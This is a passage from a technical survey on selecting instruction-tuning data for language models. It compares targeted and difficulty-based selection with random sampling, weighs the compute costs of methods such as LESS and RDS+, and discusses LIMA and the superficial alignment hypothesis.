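In *Chasing Random*, Diddee and Ippolito (2024) varied the conditions more widely. They trained LLaMA 7B on data from four pools, ranging from Dolly's 15,000 examples to 196,000 instructions that ChatGPT had made more complex. They compared four methods (ChatGPT's grades, longest responses, IFD and DEITA) with three random draws, in more than 60 configurations.

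On AlpacaEval, with a correction for the judge's preference for long answers, only DEITA beat random selection consistently, and its lead shrank when the number of selected examples rose from 5,000 to 10,000. IFD was the best method on Dolly with 5,000 examples and the worst with 10,000, so a developer who chose a method at the smaller size and then scaled up would have chosen the wrong one. Some of this reversal is probably chance, because any two sets of 10,000 from Dolly's 15,000 examples share at least half their members, which limits how much better one can be than another.

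The results depended as much on the choice of test as on the budget. Random selection came last on MMLU with every pool, but was competitive on an average that included more benchmarks. At the largest budget, the methods that did well on AlpacaEval tended to do badly on IFEval, although both are meant to measure instruction following. On LLMBar, which asks a model to judge which of two responses follows an instruction, training on the full pool beat training on any subset, selected or random.

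### Why hard examples do worse than random ones

Many of the methods that lost to random selection look for difficult examples. Pandia, Misra and Ettinger (2026), in *Rethinking Data Selection*, tested this idea in November 2026 with five measures of difficulty:

- the perplexity of the example
- the model's average confidence in the correct answer during training
- how much that confidence varies from epoch to epoch
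- how much the example's gradients vary during training
- how little the question helps a trained model predict the answer

Researchers used several measures of difficulty to select from 1% to 75% of the questions in three multiple-choice datasets, mostly about everyday situations. They trained Llama 3 8B and OLMo 2 7B three times on each selection. The best measure depended on the dataset, and random selection was often better than all of them.

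Pandia and colleagues think this is because random sets cover the pool better. They grouped the examples into clusters and measured how much each cluster's share of the chosen set differed from its share of the pool. Random sets always had the smallest mismatch. Larger mismatches went with lower accuracy (rank correlations between −0.71 and −0.90).

Those correlations probably exaggerate the effect, because they combine subsets of different sizes. A subset with 75% of the pool is bound to resemble the pool more closely than one with 1%, and it would usually train a better model anyway because it has more examples.

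Pandia and colleagues tested coverage directly and got more modest results. They divided the pool into as many clusters as there were examples to select, then took one example at random from each. On the three question sets, this did about as well as random selection. They then tried it on 50,000 examples from Tülu 3's mixture, which covers many more subjects, using three benchmarks and five subset sizes. It beat random selection in 11 of the 15 comparisons, tied one and lost three, with an average lead of 0.7 points. Choosing by difficulty could fail badly on this pool. Training on the 1% of examples where the model's confidence varied most gave a BBH score of 7.5, compared with 47.4 for a random 1%.

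But the explanation doesn't quite fit the method. Taking one example from each cluster ignores the clusters' sizes, so the subset should match the pool's proportions less closely than a random draw does. The gain on the mixed pool may come from giving rare kinds of examples a larger share of the subset, much as balanced sampling does.

Xia and colleagues' results also suggest that coverage helps but isn't enough. On OpenHermes, they selected the highest-scoring examples from each cluster instead of from the whole pool. This raised the average for highest-loss selection by 4.9 points with Llama 3 and 3.2 with Qwen2. But none of the four scoring methods they combined with clustering reached the average for random selection with either model.

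### Choosing for a named task

All these studies selected data meant to be good in general. Selection has worked better when it had a specific target. Ivison and colleagues chose 10,000 examples separately for each of seven tasks, trained Llama 2 7B on each set, and tested each model on its own task. They did this twice, choosing from the full pool of 5.8 million examples and then from the random 200,000 drawn from it. The figures are averages over the seven tasks.

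| Selection | From 200,000 | From 5.8 million |
|---|---|---|
| Plain random | 40.9 | 40.7 |
| Balanced random | 42.2 | 41.1 |
| Highest perplexity | 34.2 | 30.4 |
| Middle perplexity | 39.4 | 38.9 |
| IFD | 38.7 | 35.8 |
| LESS | 44.2 | not run |
| RDS+ | 46.4 | 50.5 |

RDS+, which compares hidden states, beat balanced random selection by 4.2 points on the small pool and 9.4 points on the full pool of 5.8 million examples. The methods that don't use the target did worse than random selection on both pools. LESS was not run on the full pool because it would have had to compute gradients three times for every example.

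An average lead of 9.4 points gives a misleading impression of what to expect on a typical task. These are the scores for the large pool:

| Task | Plain random | Balanced random | RDS+ | RDS+ lead over balanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 46.9 | 45.3 | 47.5 | 2.2 |
| GSM8K | 17.4 | 16.5 | 33.9 | 17.4 |
| BBH | 42.1 | 40.2 | 42.9 | 2.7 |
| TyDiQA | 53.2 | 50.9 | 54.9 | 4.0 |
| Codex | 26.8 | 28.2 | 32.4 | 4.2 |
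| SQuAD | 83.6 | 78.0 | 88.5 | 10.5 |
| AlpacaEval | 15.1 | 29.0 | 53.5 | 24.5 |

GSM8K and AlpacaEval account for 41.9 of the 65.5 points in the last column, or 6.0 points of the 9.4-point average across the seven tasks. The leads on the other five tasks shrink to an average of 2.4 points when compared with the better random draw on each task.

The GSM8K result is easy to believe, since RDS+ picked more step-by-step solutions for that task and the score doubled. AlpacaEval is harder to interpret because an AI judge scores the responses. Ivison and colleagues note that training on text from GPT models raises this score, so a method can gain a lot by finding responses in the right style. On the small pool, IFD got the highest AlpacaEval score (45.9) but the second-lowest average over the seven tasks.

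Ivison and colleagues averaged the random results over three draws but ran each selected set only once. Chance can't plausibly explain leads of 17 or 24 points, but it could explain a lead of 2. RDS+ also beat balanced random selection on all seven tasks with both pools, which makes chance a less likely explanation.

### One dataset for several tasks

The advantage shrinks when a single dataset must cover all the tasks, as it does for most chat models. Ivison and colleagues used RDS+ to choose 326,000 of the 5.8 million examples for all seven tasks. The model trained on them averaged 50.9, compared with 47.5 for balanced random selection and 49.5 for Tülu 2's human-curated training mixture. More than half of the lead over random selection came from GSM8K. On MMLU, both random samples scored higher than RDS+.

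They also chose 939,000 examples from the data collected for Tülu 3 and trained Llama 3.1 8B on them. RDS+ averaged 76.1 and balanced random selection 74.7, and most of this smaller lead came from AlpacaEval. On GSM8K, plain random selection did better than RDS+, scoring 81.2 to 77.6.

These selections used query examples that matched the test tasks. Ivison and colleagues also tried Arena Hard, a collection of difficult user requests, as the query set. With the Tülu 2 pool, this worked almost as well, averaging 50.4. With the Tülu 3 pool, the average fell to 67.3, more than 7 points below random selection, and the SQuAD score dropped from 87.4 to 66.3.

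### Does a closer match mean a better model?

Nayak and colleagues tested whether examples closer to the query set are more useful. They compared three representations: LESS gradients, RDS+ hidden states, and embeddings from the small encoder GTR. For each representation, they sorted their main pool from nearest to farthest, split it into ten equal groups, and trained Llama 2 7B on 500 examples from each group.

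When distance was measured with gradients, the loss on the query set rose steadily with distance for all five target tasks. The relationship was weak or inconsistent for the other two representations. For BBH, the group farthest away under RDS+ gave the lowest loss. Gradients have an advantage here because LESS uses them to estimate changes in loss.

Accuracy was less predictable than loss. When distance was measured with gradients, accuracy generally fell as distance increased on four of the five tasks. But on four of the five tasks, the group nearest by GTR gave better accuracy than the group nearest by gradients, even though the GTR group had much higher loss. A distance measure that predicts loss well therefore may not find the training data that gives the best accuracy.

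Nayak and colleagues also split the nearest tenth of the pool into ten smaller groups. Loss still followed the order that gradients predicted, but accuracy differed little between the groups. Once a selector has found the right part of the pool, it may not matter much which examples it takes from that part.

They then selected between 500 and 10,000 examples with each representation and averaged the results over three runs. Gradients gave the lowest query loss at every budget and the best accuracy on BBH, TyDiQA and MMLU-Pro, while RDS+ did best on GSM8K. Random subsets usually trailed at small budgets but became more competitive as budgets grew, and they matched or beat several selection methods on TyDiQA and MMLU-Pro. With Dolci Instruct, the newer pool, hidden states and embeddings often matched or beat gradients on BBH, Codex and GSM8K.

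The score before fine-tuning matters because a selection method can beat random selection and still make the model worse. In one of the comparisons with newer models, Qwen3 4B scored higher on MMLU-Pro before fine-tuning than after fine-tuning on any of the selected or random subsets. Nayak and colleagues suggest that the model had too little to learn from the data pool, or that its pretraining data included test questions. In Xia and colleagues' tests, both base models also scored higher on MMLU than any of the fine-tuned models.

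### How much can a score change by chance?

In August 2026, Kirouane and Petrocheilos compared selected and random data in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, training a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model to reason in Greek. They scored worked solutions by their structure, favouring those in which the writer tries an idea, notices a mistake and corrects it. They kept the 15,607 highest-scoring of 62,562 examples.

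The model trained on this selection scored 69.5, the same as a model trained on all the examples. A model trained on 15,607 random examples scored 69.0. Kirouane and Petrocheilos had predicted that selection would beat random sampling by more than 2 points, and they concluded that selection has no effect.

Their own measurements show this conclusion is too strong. They trained another version of the model three times, changing only the random seed, which sets the starting values of the added parameters and the order of the data. The scores were 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4. In the low-scoring run, the model failed to write its answer in the requested form on 41% of the questions, compared with 10% and 3% in the other two. When the seed alone can change the score this much, a single comparison can't distinguish a harmful selection method from a very good one.

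They give a standard formula for the number of runs that each side of a comparison needs:

n ≈ 2 × [ (1.96 + 1.28) × σ / Δ ]²

Here σ is the standard deviation between runs and Δ is the real difference. With n runs on each side, an experiment has a 90% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Their three runs have a standard deviation of 4.4 points, so detecting a real gain of 2 points would take about 100 runs on each side, and detecting a gain of half a point would take about 1,600. These numbers are rough because three runs give only a rough estimate of σ.

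Most studies have less noise than this. In Xia and colleagues' experiments, the averages from random draws had standard deviations of 0.5 to 0.9 points. If selected sets vary as much, detecting a one-point gain would take 6 to 18 runs with selected data and as many with random data. Published comparisons typically have one to three of each, so most reported gains of about a point are uncertain, as are most reports of no gain.

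### Why the studies disagree

The largest differences come from whether the data is selected for a specific task. Xia and colleagues, Diddee and Ippolito, and Pandia and colleagues mostly tested scores that don't use examples of a task, while Ivison and colleagues and Nayak and colleagues selected data for named tasks. With a query set of examples from the target task, a selector can look for data with a similar subject, format and style. Random selection doesn't use this information, so it does worst when the target is narrow and most of the pool is unrelated to it.

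Selection also helps only if some examples in the pool are more useful than others, which may be why the method of Jain and colleagues gained so little over random selection when the pool and the target came from the same dataset. Carefully prepared pools also reduce the gain, because they contain less bad or irrelevant data for a selector to avoid.

A larger pool also makes selection stricter. Selecting 10,000 examples keeps one in 20 from a pool of 200,000, but only about one in 580 from a pool of 5.8 million. The selected examples therefore have higher scores, which helps only if the score measures something useful. This would explain why RDS+ improved with the larger pool while IFD and highest-perplexity selection got worse.

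The advantage of selected subsets over random ones shrinks as the budget grows, because good matches run out and a random set becomes more likely to include enough useful examples. How soon this happens depends on the task. In Ivison and colleagues' experiment with 326,000 examples, random selection had caught up on MMLU and BBH but was still far behind on GSM8K.

The choice of tasks can decide which method wins. Ivison and colleagues found that RDS+ beats LESS, while Nayak and colleagues found that LESS usually beats RDS+, although both trained Llama 2 7B on data from nearly the same pool. Their results conflict less than their conclusions, because on the three tasks both studies used (BBH, GSM8K and TyDiQA), Ivison and colleagues' own figures also favor LESS, with an average of 40.3 against 38.6 for RDS+. RDS+ won overall in their study mainly because of Codex, AlpacaEval and SQuAD. Nayak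 and colleagues left out AlpacaEval because of its cost and SQuAD because models already do so well on it. RDS+ led LESS by 12.2 points on Codex, but this was a single run on only 148 problems, so the gap is about 18 problems.

### What a credible claim has to show

Nayak and colleagues come closest to an adequate test, with repeated runs, five budgets, two pools and several models, although their random baseline was only a plain draw. A convincing claim that a method beats random selection should meet these conditions:

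1. The random sets have the same size and come from the same pool. If the pool combines several sources, the comparison includes balanced as well as plain draws.
2. Both the selected and the random sets have enough training runs to detect a gain of the claimed size. Where selection itself involves chance, as in the LESS warmup, each run repeats the selection too.
3. The results include the base model before fine-tuning and a model trained on the full pool.
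4. The gain appears with more than one pool and budget, including conditions that the researchers didn't use to develop the method.
5. The researchers report every task separately, and the gain doesn't depend on one or two of them or on the preferences of an AI judge.
6. The query examples are separate from the test questions. Training on the query examples alone serves as a further baseline, because the selector has seen them and random selection hasn't.
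7. The method also beats simple rules such as taking the longest responses, since these sometimes beat random selection too.

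## When does selection repay its computing cost?

Most comparisons of selection methods give each method the same number of training examples, which leaves out the cost of choosing them. Yin and Rush instead fixed the total amount of computing, K. They looked for the subset S of the pool D that gives the best model, subject to

cost of training on S + Σ cost of scoring x (over every x in D) ≤ K.

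The first term depends on the size of the subset and the second on the size of the pool, because a selector also has to score the examples it rejects. A developer who keeps 5% of a pool scores 20 examples for every one kept. If scoring an example takes one forward pass and training on it once takes as much compute as three, then for each example kept, scoring uses the compute of 20 forward passes and training uses that of three.

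*Are Coreset Selection Methods Worth Their Cost?* (2026), a paper on general coreset selection, considers a selector useful only if it improves accuracy more than using the same amount of computing to train on more random examples.

### Adding up the cost of LESS

Training on an example once takes about as much compute as calculating its gradient, because a training step is mostly gradient calculation. One training pass over the whole pool is therefore a convenient unit of compute. Scoring the pool by perplexity takes a third of a unit, calculating one gradient per candidate takes a full unit, and matching words takes almost none. The table shows compute in these units for Xia and colleagues' LESS settings when the same model is used for selection and training.

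| Step | Share of pool | Passes | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warmup | 5% | 4 | 0.2 |
| Gradients at four checkpoints | 100% | 4 | 4.0 |
| Final training | 5% | 4 | 0.2 |
| LESS, total | | | 4.4 |
| Training on the full pool | 100% | 4 | 4.0 |

By this count, LESS trains on a twentieth of the data but uses 10% more computing than training on all of it. The result reverses if developers train on the selected set more than once, for example to try different learning rates, because they score the data only once. Two training runs take 4.6 units of computing with LESS and 8 with the full pool.

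The times measured for LESS are lower than this count implies. On a single A100 GPU, the warmup took 6 hours and the gradients took 48. The warmup is a fifth of a training pass, so a full pass would take 30 hours, and four gradients per candidate should have taken 120. Neither paper explains the difference. Yin and Rush based their estimate on the measured times, which put the warmup and gradients together at about 1.8 training passes. LESS would take 60 hours, including another 6 for the final training, while four training passes over the full pool would take 120.

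The stored gradients take up 17.7 GB (270,000 examples × 4 checkpoints × 8,192 numbers × 2 bytes). With the same settings, 5.8 million examples would need about 380 GB.

Other measurements differ widely. *Pick the Mixture, Not the Samples* (2026) tested LESS on a pool of 50,000 examples with Qwen3 8B. LESS took 70.6 GPU-hours including five training runs, while five runs on the full pool took 29.2, and the models had the same average performance score. Selection alone took about 70 hours, as much as 12 runs on the full pool. In *Model-Aware Data Selection from In-and-Out Information Interplay* (2026), LESS took 3.2 GPU-hours and IFD took 2.3, although IFD needs only two forward passes per candidate. These figures exclude time when the GPUs were idle. The implementation matters a lot, so a developer should time a method on a small part of the pool before using it on the rest.

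### Saving examples and saving computing

Papers often report how many training examples a method saves, which can overstate how much computing it saves. *Model-Aware Data Selection* introduces CAP, which needs about 2,500 examples to match the GSM8K score from 8,000 random ones. But choosing the examples took 2.8 GPU-hours on average. In Ivison and colleagues' experiments, training a 7-billion-parameter model on 10,000 examples took about half an hour on one H100 GPU. At that rate, training on the 5,500 extra random examples would take about 17 minutes. The models and hardware may differ, but the gap is large enough to suggest that CAP wouldn't reduce total computing for a single training run.

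*Fisher-Guided Submodular Data Selection for Continual Pre-Training of Large Language Models* (2026) studies a related problem, selecting text for further pretraining. Its method did better with 1 billion tokens than a baseline did with 10 billion unselected tokens. Including the computation used for selection, this tenfold saving in tokens amounted to a 3.9-fold saving in GPU-hours.

### What 600 training runs showed

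Yin and Rush trained more than 600 models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, using the same four public datasets as Xia and colleagues. They trained the models for one pass on 2.5% to 100% of the pool and tested them on MMLU, BBH and IFEval. A 7-billion-parameter model always computed the perplexity and gradient scores.

They described the results with the curve

P = P₀ + (P̄ − P₀)(1 − e^(−λC/F)),

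where P₀ is the score before fine-tuning, P̄ is the highest score the method can reach, C is the computing spent on scoring and training, and F is the cost of training on the full pool. A larger λ means that a method gains more from the same amount of computing.

In a simulation with λ set to 10 for word matching and 40 for perplexity, word matching can start training almost immediately and achieves 63% of the possible gain by the time C is 10% of F. If the selection model is as large as the model being trained, perplexity scoring uses 33% of F before training begins. By then, word matching has achieved 96% of the possible gain. A gradient method uses as much compute as a full training pass before it starts training, so under these assumptions it can never be the best choice.

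Because C includes the compute used for scoring, the formula oddly predicts that scoring alone improves the model, before any training. Yin and Rush let P₀ and P̄ vary between methods when they fitted the formula to their results, which can partly compensate for this.

The experiments gave similar results to the simulation. LESS did best when every method had the same number of training examples. When every method had the same total compute, BM25 and a small sentence encoder did better than perplexity and LESS for models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. Perplexity and LESS did better only with the 70-billion-parameter model, and only when they selected more than about 5% of the data. From the fitted curves, Yin and Rush concluded that the trained model has to be about 5 times larger than the selection model for perplexity to be worthwhile, and about 10 times larger for gradients.

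At those ratios, scoring takes about 7% of the compute of a training pass for perplexity and 18% for LESS. The ratios are rough guides. Yin and Rush tested no model between 13 and 70 billion parameters, so the figure of 5 is an extrapolation. They also trained for only one pass. If developers train for several, scoring takes a smaller share of the total compute, and selection could be worthwhile at lower ratios.

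### Do all methods reach the same ceiling?

In the simulation, no method can beat the full pool. Every method matches the full pool's score once it selects all the data, but in practice it could score higher with a smaller set and then decline as it adds worse data.

Training on selected data can match or beat training on the full pool. LESS beat the full pool in five of the nine comparisons by Xia and colleagues, though overtraining may explain part of that advantage. Ivison and colleagues found that training on 326,000 examples selected by RDS+ matched training on all 5.8 million, and that training on more than a million selected examples did better than the full pool.

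If a subset beats the full pool, a developer can't get the same result by using the selection compute to train on more of the pool. The simulation therefore underestimates the benefit of selection when the pool contains harmful data. This affects the claim that gradient-based selection can never be the best choice more than the ratios of 5 and 10, because the fitted curves let each method have its own ceiling.

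### Using the scores for several tasks

Reusing LESS's warmup and stored gradients for new tasks reduces the computing time per task. Zhao and colleagues, whose QSGS method penalises overlap between examples, used 304 GPU-hours for the warmup and 48 for gradients. Each selection then took less than an hour, and each final training run took 32 GPU-hours. The total is therefore about 385 GPU-hours for a single task, falling to about 68 per task for ten tasks.

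Yin and Rush calculated how many tasks must share the computation used for selection before LESS matches the best result that any method achieved with the same amount of computing. On MMLU with a 7-billion-parameter model, LESS matched the best result at 10 tasks and exceeded it at 20. With a 13-billion-parameter model, it matched the best result at 5 tasks and exceeded it at 10. On IFEval with the larger model, it matched the best result at 2 tasks.

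Reuse is also risky, because one unlucky warmup can affect every task. *Let the Target Select for Itself* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) ran LESS with six warmups that differed only in their training data. Pairs of warmups shared between 7% and 67% of their top 500 examples, and the trained models' TyDiQA scores ranged from 57.4 to 62.6.

TACS trains the model briefly on the query examples and scores each candidate by the percentage fall in its loss between two checkpoints. This takes two forward passes per candidate, or two thirds of a training pass, compared with 4.2 training passes for LESS. In the paper that proposes it, TACS used 69% fewer GPU-hours than LESS for selection and performed about as well. But every new task requires two more forward passes over the whole pool. By this count, TACS uses more compute in total than LESS from the seventh task onwards.

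### Cheaper scoring

A smaller selection model reduces the computation needed for every gradient. Nayak and colleagues used two models with 135 million parameters, SmolLM and SmolLM2, to choose data for Llama 2 7B, which is about 50 times larger. At that ratio, the 4.2 training passes that LESS needs for selection would fall to about 0.08. Data chosen with either small model matched or beat random data on all five tasks. At larger budgets, data chosen with small models also beat data chosen with Llama 2 7B's own gradients on three of the five.

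Not every small model selects data well. Pythia 160M, which is slightly larger than the SmolLM models, did no better than random selection on several tasks. The amount of pretraining doesn't reliably predict which model will select well either. SmolLM2 was trained on 2 trillion tokens and SmolLM on 600 billion, but neither was consistently better. A developer would need to test a small selection model before relying on it, which reduces the computing saved.

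*LESSER* keeps the large model but uses only the gradients of its output layer, so it skips the backward pass through the earlier layers. This takes 9.7 times fewer operations. Across five tasks and four models, its scores differed from those of LESS by 1.3 points on average, compared with 2.6 for random selection.

Some methods can save computing only if they use a smaller model for selection. S2L, for example, needs loss records from training on the full pool before it can select anything. *TRIM* reports that this training took 28 hours on one H200 GPU, compared with 1.4 hours for the warmup that the other methods used.

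### Large training sets

Scoring a pool takes the same amount of compute however many examples the developer keeps, so it is a smaller share of the total when the selected set is large. Scoring 5.8 million candidates with RDS+ takes as much compute as training on 1.94 million examples, according to Ivison and colleagues' formula, which the table also uses.

| Examples selected by RDS+ | Total cost, as a number of training examples | Share spent on scoring |
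|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1.95 million | 99.5% |
| 326,000 | 2.27 million | 86% |
| 2.5 million | 4.44 million | 44% |
| Full pool, no selection | 5.82 million | 0% |

Ivison and colleagues compared RDS+ with balanced random selection at equal total computing. RDS+ did better once it selected about 326,000 examples or more. At that size, it matched the average score from training on the full pool with 39% of the computing. That percentage is probably too high, because the estimate includes two forward passes per candidate and the method as described needs only one. With one pass, the figure would be 22%.

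The threshold of 326,000 applies to this pool and a 7-billion-parameter selection model. A smaller pool or selection model would probably lower it. With gradients at three checkpoints, LESS would have needed as much computing to score this pool as three training passes over it, more than the two passes used to train on all of it.

Selecting a small training set is rarely worth the computation. RDS+ took a measured 87 GPU-hours to process the 4.8 million candidates collected for Tülu 3. That is a lot of computation to choose 10,000 examples that take half an hour to train on, but it is less than a fifth of the 496 GPU-hours that Ivison and colleagues needed to train on 2.5 million.

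### Fees and labour

A count of GPU operations leaves out what developers pay to use another company's model. Having ChatGPT grade every candidate in a pool of 300,000 takes 300,000 calls. DEITA needs ChatGPT only for its 2,000 starting examples and their variants, which takes about 24,000 calls for a pool of any size if each rewrite takes one call. But the developer has to do more computing. *MADS* (2026) counts two forward passes per candidate for DEITA, and *Pick the Mixture, Not the Samples* measured 5.7 GPU-hours for scoring 200,000 candidates this way.

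Targeted methods need people to write or check query examples if no suitable set exists. At ten minutes each, the nine examples that LESS used for TyDiQA would take an hour and a half. The 1,024 that Jain and colleagues used in Train on Validation would take about 170 hours.

Selection can also save labour. Nayak and colleagues note that building an instruction dataset by hand usually takes many experiments, each of which involves changing the mixture, training a model and testing it. Training on 326,000 examples takes about 65 GPU-hours at the rate of Ivison and colleagues' largest run. Scoring with RDS+ took 87 GPU-hours, little more than one such experiment, so a developer who would otherwise try several mixtures could make up that time even if the final model were no better.

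## How small can an alignment dataset be?

AlpaGasus did well in chat tests with 9,229 training examples, and DEITA did well with a few thousand. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) had already used fewer in *LIMA*, where they trained a chat model on exactly 1,000. Researchers still argue about the paper's explanation of why this worked.

### One thousand examples

Three quarters of the LIMA set came from websites. Zhou and colleagues took 400 questions and answers from Stack Exchange forums, 200 how-to articles from wikiHow, and 150 stories and poems from a writing forum on Reddit. They wrote another 200 examples themselves, in the uniform tone of a helpful assistant, and took the remaining 50 from a collection of conventional language tasks.

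The researchers selected much of the data with simple rules. For Stack Exchange, they drew the highest-scoring questions from many forums and kept the top answer to each if it scored at least 10. They dropped answers with fewer than 1,200 or more than 4,096 characters, and answers written in the first person.

LIMA fine-tuned the 65-billion-parameter LLaMA on this set and chose the best checkpoint by hand, using 50 further prompts. Loss couldn't guide this choice, because it rose on unseen Stack Exchange text during training while the model's answers improved.

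Crowd workers then compared LIMA's answers to 300 prompts with answers from the April 2023 versions of other systems. They rated LIMA's answer at least as good in 43% of cases against GPT-4, 46% against Anthropic's Claude, 58% against Google's Bard and 65% against OpenAI's DaVinci003. LIMA also beat a 65-billion-parameter model trained on all 52,000 Alpaca examples.

These percentages include ties, in which the worker saw no significant difference. Against Claude, LIMA won 24% of the comparisons, tied 22% and lost 54%, so Claude won 69% of the comparisons excluding ties. The test prompts may also have favored LIMA. One group of researchers wrote training prompts and another wrote 230 of the test prompts, but the groups had been in contact, and Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that this left visible similarities in the data.

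### What mattered in the set

To find out why so few examples were enough, Zhou and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA on different datasets and had ChatGPT grade the model's answers for helpfulness from 1 to 6. They used at least 2,000 examples because training the smaller model on 1,000 was less stable.

- **Diversity:** 2,000 Stack Exchange examples gave better answers than 2,000 from wikiHow, where every prompt asks how to do something. The two sources differ in other ways too, so diversity may not be the only cause.
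- **Quality:** Filtered Stack Exchange answers led to grades half a point higher than unfiltered ones.
- **Quantity:** Repeatedly doubling the number of filtered Stack Exchange examples, up to 16 times the original number, didn't improve the grades.

The last result covers only extra examples from the same source that had passed the same filters. These mostly showed the model more of a style it had already learned.

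Adding a few examples of a kind the dataset lacked had a much larger effect. The original set contained no multi-turn conversations, and LIMA failed to do what the user wanted in 15 of 42 turns across ten test conversations. Zhou and colleagues added 30 sample dialogues and retrained the model from the start. It then failed in 1 of 46 turns, and the share of excellent replies rose from 45% to 76%.

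The set also included 13 harmful or abusive requests with responses that refused at least part of the request and explained why. LIMA responded safely to 24 of 30 sensitive test prompts (80%), but to only 6 of the 10 with malicious intent, and it was more likely to fail when that intent was implicit. For instance, one user wanted to secretly quieten a neighbour's dog by putting something in its food, and LIMA suggested an antihistamine and explained how to give it. With only 30 prompts, the true rate of safe responses could plausibly be anywhere from about 60% to 90%, and even 90% would be too low for a public product.

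LIMA's success in chat may not have depended on hand-picking its examples. In 2024, Zhao and colleagues trained a model on the thousand longest responses in Alpaca, all machine-written, and it beat a model trained on the LIMA set.

### The superficial alignment hypothesis

Zhou and colleagues explained their result with the superficial alignment hypothesis. Under this hypothesis, a model learns its knowledge and abilities almost entirely during pretraining, and alignment mainly teaches it which style and format to use with people. A base model trained on advice columns, textbooks and angry forum posts can continue any of them. Fine-tuning would then only have to teach it to respond in the style of the advice column. If the hypothesis is right, a small set of examples should be enough.

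LIMA's tests give limited support to such a broad claim. They measure which answer people prefer, and people may prefer an answer for its style. The paper reports no results on standard benchmarks with fixed answers, so it doesn't show whether 1,000 examples are enough for mathematics or programming.

Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024) ran that test in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*. They trained one copy of Llama 3 8B on the LIMA set and another on 1,000 examples of a single task. The task was either GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, or SubQA, whose questions need two facts to answer, such as which government post the star of a certain film held. They also had GPT-4o compare the two models' answers using LIMA's instructions for judges.

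| Task | Accuracy, LIMA set | Accuracy, task examples | Judge prefers LIMA set | Judge prefers task examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 14.7% | 46.5% | 84.4% | 0.24% |
| SubQA | 21% | 36% | 20% | 57% |

On GSM8K, the judge overwhelmingly preferred the model that got 85% of the problems wrong, but on SubQA it preferred the more accurate model. AI judges therefore don't always favour style over correctness, though *MisMo*, a large comparison of post-training methods, also found that they put style ahead of factual accuracy and safety.

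The table shows that 1,000 general examples can't replace 1,000 examples of the task. Both models trained on 1,000 examples, so the table isn't evidence that small datasets fail.

### Scores that keep rising

Raghavendra and colleagues' other objection is that performance doesn't level off after a small number of examples. They trained Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral models on sets of increasing size, from 100 examples up to 10,000 or the whole dataset, for mathematics, programming, two-step questions and instruction following. Accuracy P rose with the number of examples D roughly as a power law:

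P ∝ D^(1/b)

The constant b depends on the model and the task. If b were 5, ten times as many examples would multiply accuracy by 10^(1/5), or about 1.6. A model with 30% accuracy at 100 examples would then reach about 48% at 1,000 and 75% at 10,000. Another tenfold increase would bring accuracy to 119%, which is impossible, so the curve has to flatten. The formula describes the range the researchers tested and can't be used to predict how many examples are enough.

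Some of the gain may also come from longer training. Every model trained for three passes over its data, so a model with 100 examples processed 300, while one with 7,500 processed 22,500. LIMA trained for up to 15 passes over its small set. A fairer test would have given the small sets more passes.

To see what improved, Raghavendra and colleagues had GPT-4o sort the models' wrong answers by type of mistake. Formatting mistakes fell with the first 100 examples and changed little after that, as the hypothesis predicts. Reasoning and arithmetic mistakes kept falling as the training set grew.

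This result is consistent with the hypothesis. A base model may be able to solve a problem, but only unreliably, and more examples could make it more reliable without teaching it anything new. Settling the question requires a clearer account of what it means for a model to already have an ability.

### Measuring adaptation in bytes

Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, propose such an account. They measure how much information someone has to add to a model to get a given performance. For a task T, a target score δ and a model with weights θ, they define

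C(T, δ | θ) = length of the shortest program that scores at least δ on T when it can use θ.

The program may contain a prompt, training data or changes to the weights, but the model itself doesn't count towards the program's length. Without a model, a program that solves 90% of school mathematics problems would presumably be very long, because it would have to handle language as well as arithmetic. The hypothesis is then that many tasks that are complex on their own need only a short program once a pretrained model is available.

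Nobody can compute the length of the shortest program exactly, but any program that works sets an upper limit. The researchers built programs in three ways:

1. Put instructions or a few worked examples in the prompt and leave the weights alone.
2. Include a training set and fine-tune the model on it.
3. Include a small set of trained weights, such as a LoRA adapter, and add it to the model.

They used the model to compress prompts and training data. With the right coding scheme, a token to which the model assigns probability p takes about −log₂ p bits. In the earlier French translation example, the tokens of "Le petit chien" had probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.5, so they would take 1, 2 and 1 bits. The total is 4 bits, compared with 112 as ordinary text. Text to which the model assigns high probability therefore adds little to the program's length.

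Short programs produced most of the gain. The pretrained models in the study solved between 2.6% and 29.6% of GSM8K problems without help. A program of 4,358 bits (about 545 bytes) raised Olmo 3 32B's score to 72.2%. A program about 275 times longer, at 151 kilobytes, added only 6.2 points, for a score of 78.4%, and much longer programs did little better. The shortest programs were mostly prompts, which suggests that the model could already solve most of these problems and needed only a suitable prompt.

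This definition also answers Raghavendra and colleagues, because the length depends on the target score. The same model may need very little information to reach a fairly good score on a task, but much more to reach the best possible score on it.

Vergara-Browne and colleagues then compared pretrained models with versions that had been through their developers' full post-training. Pretrained Olmo 3 7B needed about 625 kilobytes to reach its best score on GSM8K and 3.1 megabytes on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows precise instructions. SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model, needed 6.2 gigabytes for GSM8K. After post-training, anything beyond about a kilobyte made little difference. On this account, post-training takes abilities that were hard to reach and makes them easy to use.

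The figure of 6.2 gigabytes is probably far too high. Three billion parameters at two bytes each take up about 6 gigabytes, so a program of that size could hold a complete fine-tuned copy of the model. The researchers may have missed a shorter program. The comparison also favours the post-trained models, because they had been trained on the GSM8K and IFEval training data.

Post-training may also have added new ability. The best program for pretrained SmolLM3 scored 58.4% on GSM8K, while the post-trained version scored 82.8%. If the pretrained model could already score that high, none of the programs got it to do so.

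For someone choosing data, the main limitation is that the measure counts only the finished program, not the effort of finding it. The researchers tried many settings for each method, using full training sets to build and compare programs. A developer who had seen only 545 bytes of data might not have been able to write the working 545-byte program.

### Reasoning from a thousand examples

In early 2025, two teams applied LIMA's idea to competition mathematics. They wanted a model to write out a long chain of reasoning, check it and correct its mistakes before answering. Both teams started from Qwen2.5 32B Instruct.

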